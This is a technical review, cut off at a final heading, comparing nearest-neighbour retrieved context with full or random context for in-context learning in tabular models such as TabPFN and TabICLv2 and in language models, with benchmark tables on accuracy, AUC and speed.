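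A transformer seems to need several layers for this. In Akyürek and colleagues' tests, a single layer came closest to one step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The researchers also recovered the product $X^\top Y$ and the estimated weights from a trained network's activations, the product around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. This order is consistent with the network working out the rule before applying it.

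These transformers were trained only on linear rules, so their assumption was right by design. A transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on small decision trees learned to predict those instead. With 100 examples, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a leading method for tabular data. The experiments show that transformers can learn to make full use of distant examples, but not that a language model trained on ordinary text does.

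### How many examples a description is worth

If examples mainly identify the task, a written description might replace them. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, worked out how many examples a description can replace, again for linear rules.

In the model, a task is a list of d weights, and a description gives an approximate value for each one. The description's specificity, c, is one divided by the variance of each true weight around its described value. Its reliability, p, is the probability that it is about the right task; otherwise, it is irrelevant to the task. Its worth is the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by as much as the description does.

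Suppose a description is certain to be relevant and little else is known about the task. It leaves a variance of 1/c in each weight, so the prediction error is d/c. With t examples instead, each with a noise variance of 1, the error is d/(t − d − 1). The two are equal when

$$t = c + d + 1$$

With five weights and a specificity of 100, the description is worth about 106 examples. The table shows how this number changes if the description might be irrelevant or covers only some of the weights.

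| Description, with c = 100 and d = 5 | Worth with no examples | Worth after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be relevant | 106 | 103 |
| 10% chance of being irrelevant | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Relevant, but covers only 3 of the 5 weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |

A 10% chance that the description is irrelevant reduces its worth from 106 examples to fewer than five. Following an irrelevant description does harm. In this setup, it gives an error of about 100, while always answering 0 gives an error of 50. Without examples, the best a predictor can do is move every described value a tenth of the way towards zero, which leaves an error of about 9.5 instead of 0.05. Making the description more specific barely helps, since raising c from 1 to 100 increases its worth only from 4.1 examples to 4.7.

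Examples restore most of the description's usefulness because they show whether it fits the task. Examples far from the query do this too, because the same weights apply to every input. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest including examples in a prompt when its instructions might be wrong.

### Sentiment, a secret number and 77 intents

Three tasks for language models show how much the value of distant examples depends on what the model already knows.

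Language models know sentiment labelling well from training. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on labelling film reviews and on two other tasks the models recognised, naming capitals and naming the colours of objects. A single example that didn't resemble the query gave much higher accuracy than an instruction without examples, and further examples added very little. Part of that gain probably came from showing the models the answer format, because an answer counted as correct only if the label was the most probable next token in the model's whole vocabulary.

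The models did worse with one example than with an instruction alone on two tasks they did not recognise, sorting questions by type and labelling emotions in messages. Their accuracy rose substantially with 6 examples and again with 12. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to the greater chance that one of the examples resembles the query.

Sentiment classification also becomes harder if the labels are arbitrary, such as 0 and 1 matched at random to positive and negative, because the model has to learn from the examples what each label means. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested arbitrary labels on 16 classification datasets. Large models improved steadily as the number of examples rose to 32, while small models hardly improved. The researchers also used random labels to measure how well models recognize a familiar task, and this ability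 stayed about the same regardless of the number of examples.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) reports signs of the same division inside language models. Some attention heads raise the probability of all the task's labels as a group, and largely different heads raise the probability of the right label relative to the others. The second group attends more to the query, which makes sense because the right label depends on the query, while the set of possible labels is always the same.

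Training doesn't help a model infer a secret number, so it has to rely on the prompt. The examples have no inputs to compare, so none is nearer than another and all count equally. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, each task had a hidden average of around 500. The examples were numbers scattered around that average with a standard deviation of 60, and the model had to predict the next one. Some prompts also stated a rough value for the hidden average. The most specific of these descriptions had a standard deviation of 10, which makes it as precise as the average of 36 examples (60² divided by 10²).

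For an ideal predictor with one to four examples, this description helped as much as about 35 more examples. No language model gained even a third of that when it answered immediately. When they could reason first, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal predictor. If the prompt warned of a 10% chance that the description was wrong, the benefit to an ideal predictor fell to the equivalent of 5.0 examples, almost all of it from checking the description against the examples. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 gained this much with reasoning, but the equivalent of only about 1.0 examples without it. A model can therefore have all the information it needs in the prompt and still fail to make full use of it if it answers without reasoning.

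BANKING77, a dataset of messages to a bank, has 77 labels for what the customer wants. Knowing the task helps much less here, because showing every label once takes 77 examples and many labels differ only in detail. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, retrieved the 20 nearest examples for each message from a pool with 10 per label. LLaMA-2-70B then labelled 90.6% of messages correctly, compared with 85.4% for copying the nearest example's label.

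Retrieval can help here by narrowing 77 labels to a few or by finding messages close to the query. To separate these effects, Milios and colleagues replaced the retrieved examples with others that had the same labels but were not the nearest. On a similar dataset with 64 labels, accuracy fell, so nearness itself had helped. On a dataset of about 25 emotions, the replacement made almost no difference, but the retriever may have been poor at finding messages with similar emotions. Copying the nearest example's label scored only 11 out of 100 there, against 38 for LLaMA-2-70B.

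Without retrieval, a prompt can include examples of all 77 labels in BANKING77. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) reports results on this dataset with one to five examples per label. A 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 scored 30.2% with one example per label, 70.4% with two and 77.2% with five. The stronger model, GPT-4o, fell from 80.8% with one to 71.4% with five.

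A prompt with five examples per label contains 385 examples. In Milios and colleagues' tests, a LLaMA-2 model of the same size reached 86.4% with the 20 nearest examples from a pool of 385. The prompts and model versions differed, so the 9-point gap only roughly indicates how much nearness helps on this task.

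## Tests on tables of data: local context against full context

The simplest way to test whether nearness matters is to give a model all the examples, then only the nearest ones, and compare its predictions. With text, the order of the examples and the choice of encoder can also affect the result.

Tables largely avoid both problems. Row order doesn't affect the predictions of networks like TabPFN, and distance is easy to define because a researcher can put every column on the same scale and measure how far apart two rows are. The same network also accepts any number of rows, so using the full context means setting k, the number of neighbours, to the total number of rows.

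Researchers have run versions of this test since 2024, and the result has changed. The first TabPFN was more accurate with local context than with full context. With models from 2026, a small local context reduces accuracy somewhat, and its main advantage is speed.

### Six rings and 1,000 points

Thomas, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the test in *Retrieval & Fine-Tuning for In-Context Tabular Models*. They generated 1,000 points in three pairs of concentric circles, with one circle of each pair in each class. To classify a new point, a model has to identify which of the six circles the point lies on.

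The first TabPFN failed to separate the circles when given all 1,000 points as context, but with the same weights it separated them easily when given only the 100 points nearest to each query. As the number of circles grew, contexts of 10, 30, 100 and 300 neighbours all beat the full context on average over 25 runs.

The failure is probably due to bias, which also levelled off in Nagler's simulation of the same model. Lack of room can't explain it, since all 1,000 points fitted into the context and TabPFN's training had included tables of about that size. Six rings are a complicated pattern, but the boundary near any one query is a short arc. A model that can fit only simple boundaries can fit a different one for each query, and together these trace the rings. Thomas and colleagues compare this to fitting a separate straight line around each point on a curve.

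Using neighbours also lets predictions improve as the pool grows, even when the context size is fixed. Suppose a model has room for 1,000 rows. A random 1,000 rows are about as informative from a pool of 100,000 as from a pool of 10,000, but the nearest 1,000 are closer to the query in the larger pool. On three large real datasets, TabPFN's predictions kept improving as the pool grew when it was given neighbours, but improved little with random rows.

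Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a language model that reads tables as text, where each row takes up many tokens. They trained the model on retrieved rows and then tested it on new datasets. Its median error fell in proportion to

$$D^{-0.102} \quad\text{for classification and}\quad D^{-0.053} \quad\text{for numerical prediction,}$$

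where D is the number of rows in the pool. A pool ten times larger therefore reduced the error by about 21% and 11%.

### The gain from retrieval and the gain from fine-tuning

Thomas and colleagues' full method, LoCalPFN, adds fine-tuning to retrieval. For each dataset, it picks random rows, finds the neighbours of each, and splits these neighbours into examples and queries. It then adjusts TabPFN's weights to predict the queries' labels better. Fine-tuning goes beyond in-context learning, but the team also tested retrieval with the original weights, so the gain from retrieval can be separated from the gain from fine-tuning.

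The table shows their results on 95 real datasets, measured by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. With two classes, AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Small datasets have fewer than 2,000 rows, and the largest has 130,064.

| Method | All 95 | 47 small | 48 larger |
|---|---|---|---|
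| Plain nearest neighbours, without TabPFN | 0.812 | 0.781 | 0.848 |
| TabPFN, about 1,000 random rows | 0.867 | 0.849 | 0.884 |
| TabPFN, up to 3,000 random rows | 0.873 | 0.852 | 0.893 |
| TabPFN, nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.864 | 0.916 |
| LoCalPFN (neighbours and fine-tuning) | 0.908 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.892 | 0.861 | 0.931 |

Compared with 1,000 random rows, retrieval added 0.024 on average and fine-tuning added another 0.017. But on the larger datasets, the gain from retrieval mixes two effects, because the neighbours are closer to the query and also come from rows that the random context left out. The small datasets isolate the effect of nearness better because they fit entirely into a context of 3,000 rows, so they compare using all the rows with using only the nearest ones. The nearest rows still scored higher, but only by 0.012, and the 95% confidence intervals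 just overlap.

Another test gave TabPFN access to every row without using nearness. Thomas and colleagues split each table into blocks of 3,000 rows, made a prediction from each block, and averaged the predictions. Averaging did better than a single random context but worse than a context of nearest neighbours, so access to more rows did not fully explain the advantage of using neighbours on these datasets.

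Choosing one better context for all queries may not help much either. *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (2026) compared random rows with rows selected to be diverse. Diverse selections scored within about one AUC point of random ones but took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Larger random contexts were more accurate and more stable, apparently because they covered more of the possible inputs.

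The gains from retrieval and fine-tuning are not additive. Fine-tuning on random contexts improved TabPFN, but giving that fine-tuned version neighbours at prediction time did not improve it further. The best results came from using neighbours in both fine-tuning and prediction. The 0.017 in the table is therefore the benefit of fine-tuning with neighbours, which may differ from the benefit of fine-tuning in general.

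### Full context beyond 100,000 rows

Retrieval was also attractive in 2024 because long contexts took too much memory. A standard attention calculation stores a score for every pair of rows, or 10 billion scores for 100,000 rows.

Sergazinov and Yin (2025), in *Chunked TabPFN*, removed this limit without changing the model's weights or approximating its output. Their program reads the rows in blocks and keeps only running totals. In the earlier customer prompt, for example, the exponentials of the three scores were 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. A program could read the first two examples, store the sum of their exponentials (10.11) and the weighted sum of their value vectors, and discard everything else. It would then add the third example's contribution to each sum and divide the weighted sum by the sum of the exponentials. Apart from rounding, the output is the same as when all three examples are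 processed at once.

They applied this to the second version of TabPFN, which was designed for up to 10,000 rows, on 15 datasets with more than 15,000 rows each. Average AUC rose steadily up to 100,000 rows, and errors in numerical predictions fell until about 20,000 rows. With more rows, predictions clearly improved on about half of the datasets and stayed about as accurate on the rest.

This shows that a model can benefit from contexts far longer than its makers intended. Sergazinov and Yin did not test the same model with nearest neighbours as its context, so their result doesn't establish that distant rows are as good as near ones. The gains may have come from lower variance, as in Nagler's simulation.

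Newer models can handle large tables directly. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that compresses each row into a single vector, then makes predictions by letting the query attend to the labelled rows. The network was trained entirely on artificial tables, with 1,024 rows per table at first, then up to 10,240 and finally 60,000. It rescales its attention scores according to the number of rows to counter attention dilution. Without tuning, it had the best average rank of the methods compared on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets.

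An older method of using local contexts made TabICLv2 worse. A random forest (a set of decision trees) splits the table into groups of similar rows, and the network predicts from the query's group. This had improved both TabPFN v2 and the first TabICL on large datasets. But on datasets of more than 10,000 rows, it lowered TabICLv2's average accuracy from 85.7% to 84.8%. For numerical predictions, the share of variation explained (R²) fell from 0.720 to 0.687.

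### Thirty-two neighbours instead of the whole table

In *Localized TabICLv2*, Guta (2026) tested nearest-neighbour selection on the same model. The program compares rows using the vectors TabICLv2 has already computed, selects the k nearest to each query, and passes only those to the final stage. The local and full-context versions use the same row vectors, so they differ mainly in the context the final stage receives.

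Guta first varied k without fine-tuning, on eight datasets with about 10,700 to 228,000 training rows. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the full-context model's accuracy.

| k | Accuracy kept, as reported | Average of the eight separate results | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.93% | 97.7% | 3.04 times |
| 32 | 97.57% | 97.9% | 2.14 times |
| 64 | 98.40% | 98.0% | 1.11 times |
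| 128 | 98.90% | 98.2% | 0.66 times |

The reported averages differ from the averages calculated from the individual dataset results, which rise by only half a percentage point. Accuracy increases with k in both columns, but the rate of increase is uncertain. Results also vary a lot between datasets. At k = 128, the local version kept all of the accuracy on a credit-card fraud dataset but only 94.5% of it on one called jannis.

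Guta then fixed k at 32 and tested the local version on 38 classification datasets from TabArena, another benchmark. Accuracy was 88.5% with full context and 86.1% with neighbours alone, so the local version kept 97.31% of the full model's accuracy without fine-tuning. Guta also fine-tuned the network to work with local contexts, using new artificial tables instead of the test datasets. This raised accuracy to 87.3%, or 98.64% of the full model's, and recovered about half of the loss.

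Accuracy understates the loss when most rows have the same label. On the 30 datasets with two classes, average AUC fell from 0.855 with full context to 0.827 with the fine-tuned local version. XGBoost, trained on all the rows, averaged 0.826. On one of the datasets, coil2000, accuracy barely changed (94.0% against 93.9%), but AUC fell from 0.779 to 0.703, so the local version was much worse at ranking cases by risk.

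The model still did much more than count the labels of its 32 neighbours. It beat both a majority vote of those neighbours and XGBoost trained on them alone, each on 37 of the 38 datasets. This fits the earlier finding that language models can do well with examples whose labels would be a poor guide on their own.

Learned distances worked better than distances between the raw columns. With fine-tuning, average AUC on the two-class datasets was 0.827 with learned distances and 0.816 with raw ones. But learned distances gave a higher AUC on only 20 of the 30 datasets, and two datasets account for about half of the difference in the averages. In 2024, Thomas and colleagues had found raw distances very competitive for TabPFN, possibly because each column of a table usually means something on its own.

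### How large the speed gain is

When the program processed many queries together, the local version ran a median of 2.18 times as fast as full context over 15 large datasets. This ratio rose with the size of the table, from 0.77 (slower than full context) with 10,700 training rows to 3.5 with about 228,000. For a single query, the local version was a median of about 249 times as fast over six datasets. On the largest of these, full context took 77 seconds and the local version took 0.06 seconds.

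The number of attention scores explains much of the difference. With n labelled rows and m queries, full context requires about

$$n(n + m)$$

scores, because the rows attend to one another and each query attends to every row. With neighbours, each query has its own context, so the total is about

$$m k^2$$

Take a table with 10,000 rows and 2,500 queries:

| Context | Attention scores |
|---|---|
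| All 10,000 rows, shared by all queries | 125 million |
| 32 neighbours for each query | 2.6 million |
| 224 neighbours for each query | 125 million |
| 8,192 neighbours for each query | 168 billion |

By this count, local contexts save computation only up to 224 neighbours. The actual limit is lower, because graphics processors handle one long context more efficiently than thousands of short ones. In Guta's tests, the local version was already slower than full context at k = 128 on most of the eight datasets.

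This explains why Hosseinzadeh, Labach and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about speed in *TabDPT-Turbo*. Their model succeeds the one in *TabDPT* (Ma, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), which relied on retrieved neighbours in both training and prediction. They trained the new model on contexts of up to 32,000 rows so that it would no longer need retrieval. With this model, retrieval was at least 100 times slower than full context, and nearly 1,000 times slower with 8,192 neighbours.

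The 249-fold speedup for single queries also depends on the full-context model processing the whole table again for every call. On the largest table, the model took 76.8 seconds to answer one query and 76.9 seconds to answer 500, so nearly all of that time went into processing the table. A program can avoid repeating this work by storing the result, as Hollmann and colleagues did with a smaller table.

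Prior Labs reports that storing the rows' keys and values makes TabPFN-3's predictions 10 to 1,000 times faster. With batches of 100 queries, each query then takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds. Guta's local version took 0.7 to 0.9 milliseconds per query in batches of the same size. The models and processors differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that storing the processed table could remove much of the advantage of using neighbours. TabPFN-3 still has to process the table once, which takes about 107 seconds for a million rows, and the stored result takes about 7 gigabytes for each of the eight copies of the model that it normally averages.

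### Why neighbours stopped improving accuracy

The models changed in several ways between 2024 and 2026, and the tests changed too, so no single comparison explains the reversal.

Using only nearby examples removes less bias when the base model is better. The rules a network can recognise depend on the artificial tables it was trained on. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-2.5 performed poorly on rapid oscillations, and reports that TabPFN-3 handles them well after changes to how its artificial tables are generated. The rings are a similar pattern, since the class alternates with distance from the centre. A newer model might therefore separate the rings with all 1,000 points in its context.

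Training on larger tables clearly helped TabICLv2. On datasets with more than 10,000 rows, its average rank was 14.9, about the same as XGBoost's, after training on tables of 1,024 rows. Its rank improved to 5.5 after training on tables of up to 10,240 rows and to 4.7 after training on up to 60,000. The later stages added only 10% more training steps, so table size probably mattered more than the extra training. But table size can't be the whole explanation, because the first TabICL had also trained on progressively larger tables, and splitting the data into local groups still improved it.

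Qu and colleagues think rescaled attention is why TabICLv2 no longer benefits from local groups. They tested the rescaling on a problem that retrieval would also solve, in which one class had only one labelled row while the number of rows from other classes grew to 15,000. The model with their rescaling classified all 20 queries near that row correctly throughout, whereas a version without rescaling became less accurate as rows were added.

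Rescaling did not work on its own, however. Before TabICLv2 trained on larger tables, it already used rescaling but ranked no better than XGBoost on large datasets. The version of TabPFN that Sergazinov and Yin tested used ordinary attention, yet still benefited from tens of thousands of extra rows. TabICLv2 also differs from the first TabICL in its artificial training tables and in how early it uses the labels, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling.

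The small k probably explains part of the loss in Guta's tests. TabICLv2 was trained with at least about 300 labelled rows in context, but Guta's contexts had only 16 to 128. They were also a tiny share of the available rows, with 32 neighbours making up 0.014% of the largest table. On the noisy curve with 20,000 examples, the best window contained about 2,460. Thomas and colleagues set k to ten times the square root of the number of rows, up to a maximum. Without that maximum, their rule would select about 1,030 neighbours from Guta's smallest table and 4,770 from the largest.

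Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested much larger neighbourhoods, and their results support this explanation. Full context beat retrieval at every k except 8,192, where neighbours did better. At that setting, average AUC was 0.917 with neighbours and 0.915 with full context, a negligible difference. For numerical predictions, R² was 0.83 with neighbours and 0.80 with full context, so neighbours reduced the unexplained variation by about 15%. Tables with 8,192 rows or fewer have the same context either way, so these differences must come from the larger tables.

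Retrieval can therefore still improve accuracy in some cases, but it takes a lot of computation. *LimiX* (2025) describes a model that does this in two passes. The first pass processes all the rows and records how much attention the query gives to each one. The second makes the prediction using only the rows with the highest scores. This method can't save time, since the model has to read the full table before it can select any rows, but it uses the model's own attention to determine which rows count as near.

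### A comparison that could separate the causes

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train several versions of one model that differ only in their artificial data, the size of their training tables, or whether they rescale attention. They would then fix the weights and test every version on the same datasets, including the rings. In separate runs, each version would receive all the rows, the k nearest rows, and k random rows, with k ranging from 16 to the size of the table. Comparing the nearest rows with the random rows would separate the effect of nearness from that of having fewer examples.

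| Cause of the reversal | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Better base model | Neighbours help versions trained on simpler data, even on small tables |
| Larger training tables | Neighbours help once a table is larger than those in training |
| Rescaled attention | Neighbours help versions without rescaling, and more so on larger tables |
| Small k | Neighbours match or beat full context once k is large enough |

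More than one of these could be true. Qu and colleagues already have versions with and without rescaling and from each stage of training, but compared them using full contexts. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues varied k over a wide range, but in a single model that combined long training contexts with rescaled attention. Running Qu and colleagues' existing versions with neighbours as context would test the effects of table size and rescaling without training a new model.

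## Tests on language models: more examples against nearer examples

Researchers have also compared near examples with random ones on language models, though mostly on models from 2025 or earlier. When a task has a fixed list of labels, the advantage of near examples shrinks as the number of examples grows. In one translation test, the advantage had not shrunk at 100 examples. On maths problems, the most similar examples sometimes led to worse results than the least similar ones.

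### Three kinds of context

A retrieved context holds the k examples nearest to the query, so it changes with every query. A random context also has k examples, but they are chosen without regard to the query. A fixed set is usually chosen at random too, but it has hundreds or thousands of examples and is used for every query. Papers often call prompts of this size "many-shot".

As with tables, comparing k retrieved examples with k random ones shows the effect of nearness, and comparing small random sets with large ones shows the effect of number. In practice, people often choose between a few retrieved examples and a large fixed set, which differ in both nearness and number.

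A large random set also contains some near examples. BANKING77, the bank dataset with 77 labels, has 10,003 training messages. Ten random messages have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten nearest to a query, while 1,500 random messages have an 80% chance. Once the set includes the whole pool, retrieval can change only the order of the examples. The advantage of retrieval must therefore disappear as the set grows, and the experiments measure how quickly this happens.

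### Up to 2,000 examples on tasks with many labels

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave language models up to about 2,000 examples on five classification tasks. The models were Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and three versions of Llama-2 7B with context windows of about 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. The researchers chose near examples with BM25, which matches words, and averaged the results for random examples over 10 draws. Each test had 250 queries, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

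Increasing the number of random examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of Llama-2 with an 80,000-token context window by an average of 36.8 points. The table compares the effects of number and nearness when the context window is full. The shortest window held 100 to 162 examples, depending on the task, and the longest held 1,750 to 2,000.

| Task (number of labels) | Short window, random | Short window, nearest | Long window, random | Long window, nearest |
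|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, question types (6) | 80.5 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| TREC-fine, detailed types (50) | 61.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
| NLU, requests to an assistant (68) | 76.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| BANKING77, bank messages (77) | 56.4 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Clinic-150, requests on many subjects (151) | 60.9 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |

On BANKING77, the 100 nearest examples did better than 1,750 random ones. Near examples also did better on TREC-fine and NLU, but by less than 2 points, which could be chance. The larger random sets did better on TREC and Clinic-150. The comparison is rough because the long-window version of Llama-2 had extra training on long documents.

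With equal numbers of examples, the benefit of retrieval on BANKING77 fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500. In the table, the remaining gap in the long window is 2.6 to 5.0 points. The gap reached 9.1 points for Mistral on TREC-fine, so retrieval still helped some models noticeably. Part of the decline comes from the test itself, because the program filled the remaining places at random when too few examples shared a word with the query.

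The number of examples a model can use seems to depend on the number of labels. The 80,000-token Llama-2 reached 95% of its best accuracy with 75 random examples on TREC, 500 on TREC-fine and NLU, 750 on BANKING77 and 1,000 on Clinic-150. Removing half the labels from Clinic-150 reduced the share of the context window needed to reach this level from half to under a quarter. But removing half the labels from TREC-fine and NLU slightly raised the share needed, so other factors must matter too.

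In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small language models on whether one sentence follows from another, a task with only two or three labels. A few examples that represented each label did as well as larger sets or better, although the results varied by model and dataset.

Bertsch and colleagues also gave two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 50 to 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. The models' accuracy rose at first but levelled off fairly early. Some of the improvement came from learning the list of labels, since these models could answer with labels that did not exist, whereas the researchers had restricted the smaller models to valid ones.

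### Shuffled and sorted examples

The order of examples matters less in long prompts for classification. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling 10.

Sorting the examples by label lowered the accuracy of Llama-2 with a 32,000-token context window by 25.7 points when the prompt held 1,169 examples from Clinic-150. Sorting had little effect on short prompts, where few labels appear more than once. A company could easily make this mistake by pasting in a spreadsheet sorted by department.

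### Does the gain come from finding examples or combining them?

A long prompt could help in two ways. The query has more examples to attend to, so some of them are more likely to be relevant. The examples also attend to one another as the model reads them, so the model could form a better representation of the task from all of them together.

Bertsch and colleagues tested these explanations by limiting attention between examples. They divided the prompt into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block and a few others, while the query could still attend to everything. The table shows accuracy on BANKING77 with 500 examples in blocks of 50.

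| Blocks each example can attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier blocks (normal attention) | 80.0% |
| Its own block only | 18.7% |
| Its own and the one before | 51.2% |
| Its own and the first in the prompt | 62.2% |
| Its own, the first and the one before | 75.1% |
| Its own, the first and the two before | 77.5% |

The first block matters because transformers tend to put a lot of attention on the start of a prompt, whatever it contains. When examples could attend only to that block and two neighbouring ones, the model lost only 2.5 points, so direct attention between distant examples added little.

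Bertsch and colleagues then kept the block size fixed and added more blocks. When blocks had at least about 10 examples, this raised accuracy greatly, even though each example still attended to only a few blocks. With smaller blocks, accuracy was poor no matter how many there were. They concluded that long prompts help mainly because the query can retrieve from more relevant examples.

The test supports this explanation but doesn't rule out joint processing. Information can pass from block to block through the layers. At two blocks per layer, it can cross all 10 blocks in five of Llama-2 7B's 32 layers. The query could also combine evidence from many examples instead of picking out a few.

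The harm from sorting fits the results on blocks. Sorting surrounds an example with others that have the same label, so if an example gets most of its context from those around it, the model can't contrast it with examples that have different labels.

### Tasks where near examples keep their advantage

*Refract ICL* (Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) found that careful selection of examples still helped in very long prompts. It tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a window of 2 million tokens, with up to 2,000 examples. Retrieved examples beat random ones throughout on two of the tasks, ATIS (labelling the parts of flight requests) and BC5CDR (finding chemicals and diseases in biomedical text). On some other datasets, adding random examples did not reliably improve the results.

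The table shows their gains with TF-IDF retrieval over a prompt with no examples. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. F1 combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | No examples | 1 random | 1 nearest | 100 random | 100 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese translation (BLEU) | 0.30 | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.38 |
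| Spotting counterfactual statements (F1) | 0.41 | +0.12 | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.35 |
| Labelling flight requests (F1) | 0.16 | +0.67 | +0.74 | +0.76 | +0.80 |

For translation, a single near example helped about as much as 100 random ones. The advantage of near examples over random ones was 0.10 with one example and 0.12 with 100. For counterfactual statements, the advantage fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

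The type of answer probably explains the difference. A hundred random examples can show both labels of a yes-or-no task many times. But the translations came from technical documentation, which reuses terms and phrases, and a random example helps only if it happens to share them with the query.

Retrieval doesn't help on every task that involves producing text, though. When Bertsch and colleagues had models summarise chat conversations, retrieved examples did no better than random ones and sometimes slightly worse. A summary takes its content from the conversation being summarised, so seeing a similar conversation helps less.

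Two older models in Akula and colleagues' tests got worse with long prompts. Flan-PaLM 2, with a context window of 8,000 tokens, often did worse with more than about 10 examples. On flight requests, its gain with TF-IDF fell from 0.83 at 10 examples to 0.16 at 30. The first Gemini, with a context window of 32,000 tokens, often did worse with more than about 30 examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro generally improved or levelled off as the number of examples grew.

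Akula and colleagues also tried emphasising difficult examples. Their method, Refract ICL, first has the model answer every example without help. The prompt then shows the model's own answer beside each example and ends by repeating the examples the model got wrong. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, this usually changed scores by a few hundredths, with the largest gains on tasks with few labels. The repetition contributed little, since leaving it out made no difference on six of 11 datasets and lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.03 on the other five.

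### Worked solutions to maths problems

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models up to 128 examples, choosing either those most similar to the query or those least similar. The most similar examples worked better on BANKING77, a labelling task. On reasoning tasks (geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories), where the examples included worked solutions, the most similar examples tended to do worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set.

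In one geometry query, a right-angled triangle has short sides of 60 and 80, and a line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees. The task is to find the length of one part of that side. The retriever chose a problem that also had a diagram of right-angled triangles and an unknown length. But its triangles had angles of 60 degrees, and it was solved by repeatedly halving the longest side, which doesn't work for the query.

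More worked solutions mainly helped models that reason before answering. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, but with its reasoning switched off, its accuracy with 128 examples was only 65.8%. For models without a reasoning mode, accuracy varied erratically and often fell with more examples.

Chung and colleagues also tested whether the models used the solutions or only the answers. They replaced every solution with the one from the first example but kept the questions and answers. Qwen3-14B did about as well as before with 16 examples, but with 128 its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.6%, which suggests that it used some of the methods in the solutions.

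When Chung and colleagues shuffled worked solutions, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of examples grew, the opposite of the effect in classification. They then arranged the examples so that each followed smoothly from the last, by treating them as points in embedding space and looking for a path through them with short steps and few sharp turns. With 64 geometry examples, this ordering raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8%, but with 128 it made almost no difference.

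### Three retrieved solutions that cut accuracy to 26.5%

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the largest loss from retrieval in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*. They gave Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, problems from MATH500, a set of competition maths problems. The examples were the model's own successful solutions to other problems.

| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt tokens | Accuracy | Answered an example instead |
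|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 3 retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |
| 1 retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |

With three retrieved solutions, the model often gave the answer to one of the examples. To test the effect of length, the researchers cut the retrieved solutions from three to one, which made the prompt about as long as the one with three random solutions. Accuracy returned to about 68%. It was 87.5% without any examples, so even the random solutions lowered accuracy.

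This doesn't show that nearness caused the loss, because the retriever's pool contained only problems that the model sometimes got wrong, and their solutions were much longer. Cutting three solutions to one also removed two problems that the model might answer by mistake. The number of problems alone can't explain the loss, because three random solutions caused far fewer of these mistakes. Length and similarity could both have contributed, and a test with three random solutions totalling 11,000 tokens would help to separate their effects.

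A further experiment tested prompt length more directly. For each problem, the team wrote a paraphrase that could be solved the same way and used it as the example. Accuracy was higher with this example than with no examples or with unrelated ones. The team then lengthened the prompt by repeating the paraphrase or by adding unrelated examples. Accuracy rose at first, but eventually fell below that of a prompt without examples. This happened even when the prompt contained only copies of the paraphrase, so irrelevant examples can't fully explain the drop.

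The collapse also occurred with only one model on one task. The table shows the results from all four settings in which the researchers compared random and retrieved examples, using three examples per prompt.

| Task and model | No examples | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Ministral 3 8B | 87.5% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
| MATH500, Gemma 4 E4B | 67.7% | 77.9% | 74.1% |
| Following instructions, Gemma 4 E4B | 39.8% | 34.6% | 37.4% |
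| Finding a name in a list, Qwen3-8B | 31.3% | 46.1% | 44.0% |

In the other three settings, random and retrieved examples gave scores within 4 points of each other. Gemma's gain on MATH500 may have come mostly from learning the answer format. Gemma often failed to put its answer in the required box, and it got about 91% right without examples when another model extracted its answers.

### Why a fixed set is cheaper

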